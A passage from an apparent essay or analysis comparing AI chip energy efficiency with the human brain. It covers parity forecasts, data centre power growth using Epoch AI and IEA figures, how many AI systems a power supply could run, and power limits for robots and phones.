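Jesse Hoogland had said that a large efficiency advantage for the brain would make him think human-level AI was further away. Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which a chipmaker announces new transistors that are ten times as efficient. With a two-year doubling time, this would bring the parity date forward by 6.6 years, but Byrnes said the announcement would have only a very indirect effect on his expectations about AI. Developers could train larger models on the same power, but they would not know any more about how to build a capable system.

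Cannell also treats knowledge of algorithms as a separate requirement. He wrote that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about a thousand GPUs in perhaps a month, for about $1 million. On that view, researchers already had sufficient hardware but still lacked the algorithm.

Other factors that affect AI progress can also improve faster than chip efficiency. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token of equally good AI output fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Chips that improve by 40% a year would become only about 1.9 times as efficient over that period. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so better software may not explain the whole difference.

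FLOP/J also leaves out the need for training data. By Cannell's count, a person takes in about 10 billion words in 64 years, while GPT-3's training text contained about 400 billion tokens. He suggests that the model needed so much partly because it had to learn what words mean without seeing or touching anything. A more efficient chip can process the text with less energy, but it does not add text or reduce the amount a model needs.

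### Power supply and the number of systems

Efficiency matters most when power is scarce. If P is the available power in watts, E the efficiency in FLOP/J and R the FLOP/s that one system needs, the number of systems that can run at once is

N = P × E ÷ R

Ostrovsky thinks US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if current trends continue. At Sharma's sustained efficiency, 100 gigawatts would run 100 million systems at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or a million at 10^17. At parity it would run 5 billion, whichever brain estimate is right, because each system would use 20 watts.

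These totals depend heavily on how much computing a task takes. Including the rest of the data centre, GLM 5.2 used 190 watt-hours to save 1.64 hours of expert work, or 116 watts per expert replaced. If that held for much more work of the same kind, 100 gigawatts could replace the labour of about 860 million experts at a time, well before GPUs reach parity with the brain.

Developers have not waited for efficiency to provide more computing. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, or 3.3 times a year. Dividing one by the other gives the gain in computing per watt:

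3.28 ÷ 2.30 = 1.43

This is close to the 40% yearly efficiency gain that Epoch AI measured for leading chips. Measured in doublings, about 30% of the growth in computing came from efficiency and 70% from using more electrical power. Both records cover only about two years and a few sites, so the match is partly luck.

Worldwide growth follows a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if new chips become 40% more efficient each year, the electrical power they need still grows 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at full load.

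Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from 270 in 2020, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that data centres' total consumption will double by 2030 and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple. The agency expects this growth even though the energy used per AI task is falling quickly, because more people are using AI and agents use more energy than chatbots.

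Byrnes argued that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity. Cannell largely agreed, saying that GPU production was by far the tighter limit at the time. But he added that if each system needed 20 kilowatts, the world's power production of under 5 terawatts would support at most 250 million systems. The 30 gigawatts for existing AI chips is still under 1% of Cannell's 5 terawatts.

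The power shortage is more local. Ostrovsky reports that developers have struggled to connect to the electricity grid, and some have built their own gas turbines instead. At a site with a fixed power supply, a 40% gain in chip efficiency provides 40% more computing without a new power line. This benefit grows with every generation of chips, with no special jump in the year of parity.

FLOP/J is an incomplete measure even of how many AI systems can run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based on computing capacity alone would have underestimated the capacity to run agents at the end of that year by about 43%.

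### Robots and portable devices

The brain's 20 watts is a relevant standard for a machine that runs on a battery, because its energy supply is fixed. At a sustained 10^12 FLOP/J, a robot with 20 watts for computing gets 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 2% of the middle brain estimate. Performing 10^15 FLOP/s on board would take a kilowatt. A two-kilowatt-hour battery that powered only the computing, and no motors, would last two hours at that efficiency and 100 hours at parity.

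Cannell thinks energy efficiency is extremely important for robots and partly explains why they have lagged behind other kinds of AI. A robot that runs its own model also gets none of the savings from batching. It could send its hardest problems to a data centre, but then it would depend on a wireless connection and have to wait for answers.

Smaller models also save energy. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading models becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, much sooner than a 40% annual efficiency gain could achieve. That hardware is a GPU, which needs far more power than a phone can supply. Even at parity, a phone could not run a brain's worth of computing continuously, because a 15 watt-hour battery would power a 20-watt chip for only 45 minutes.
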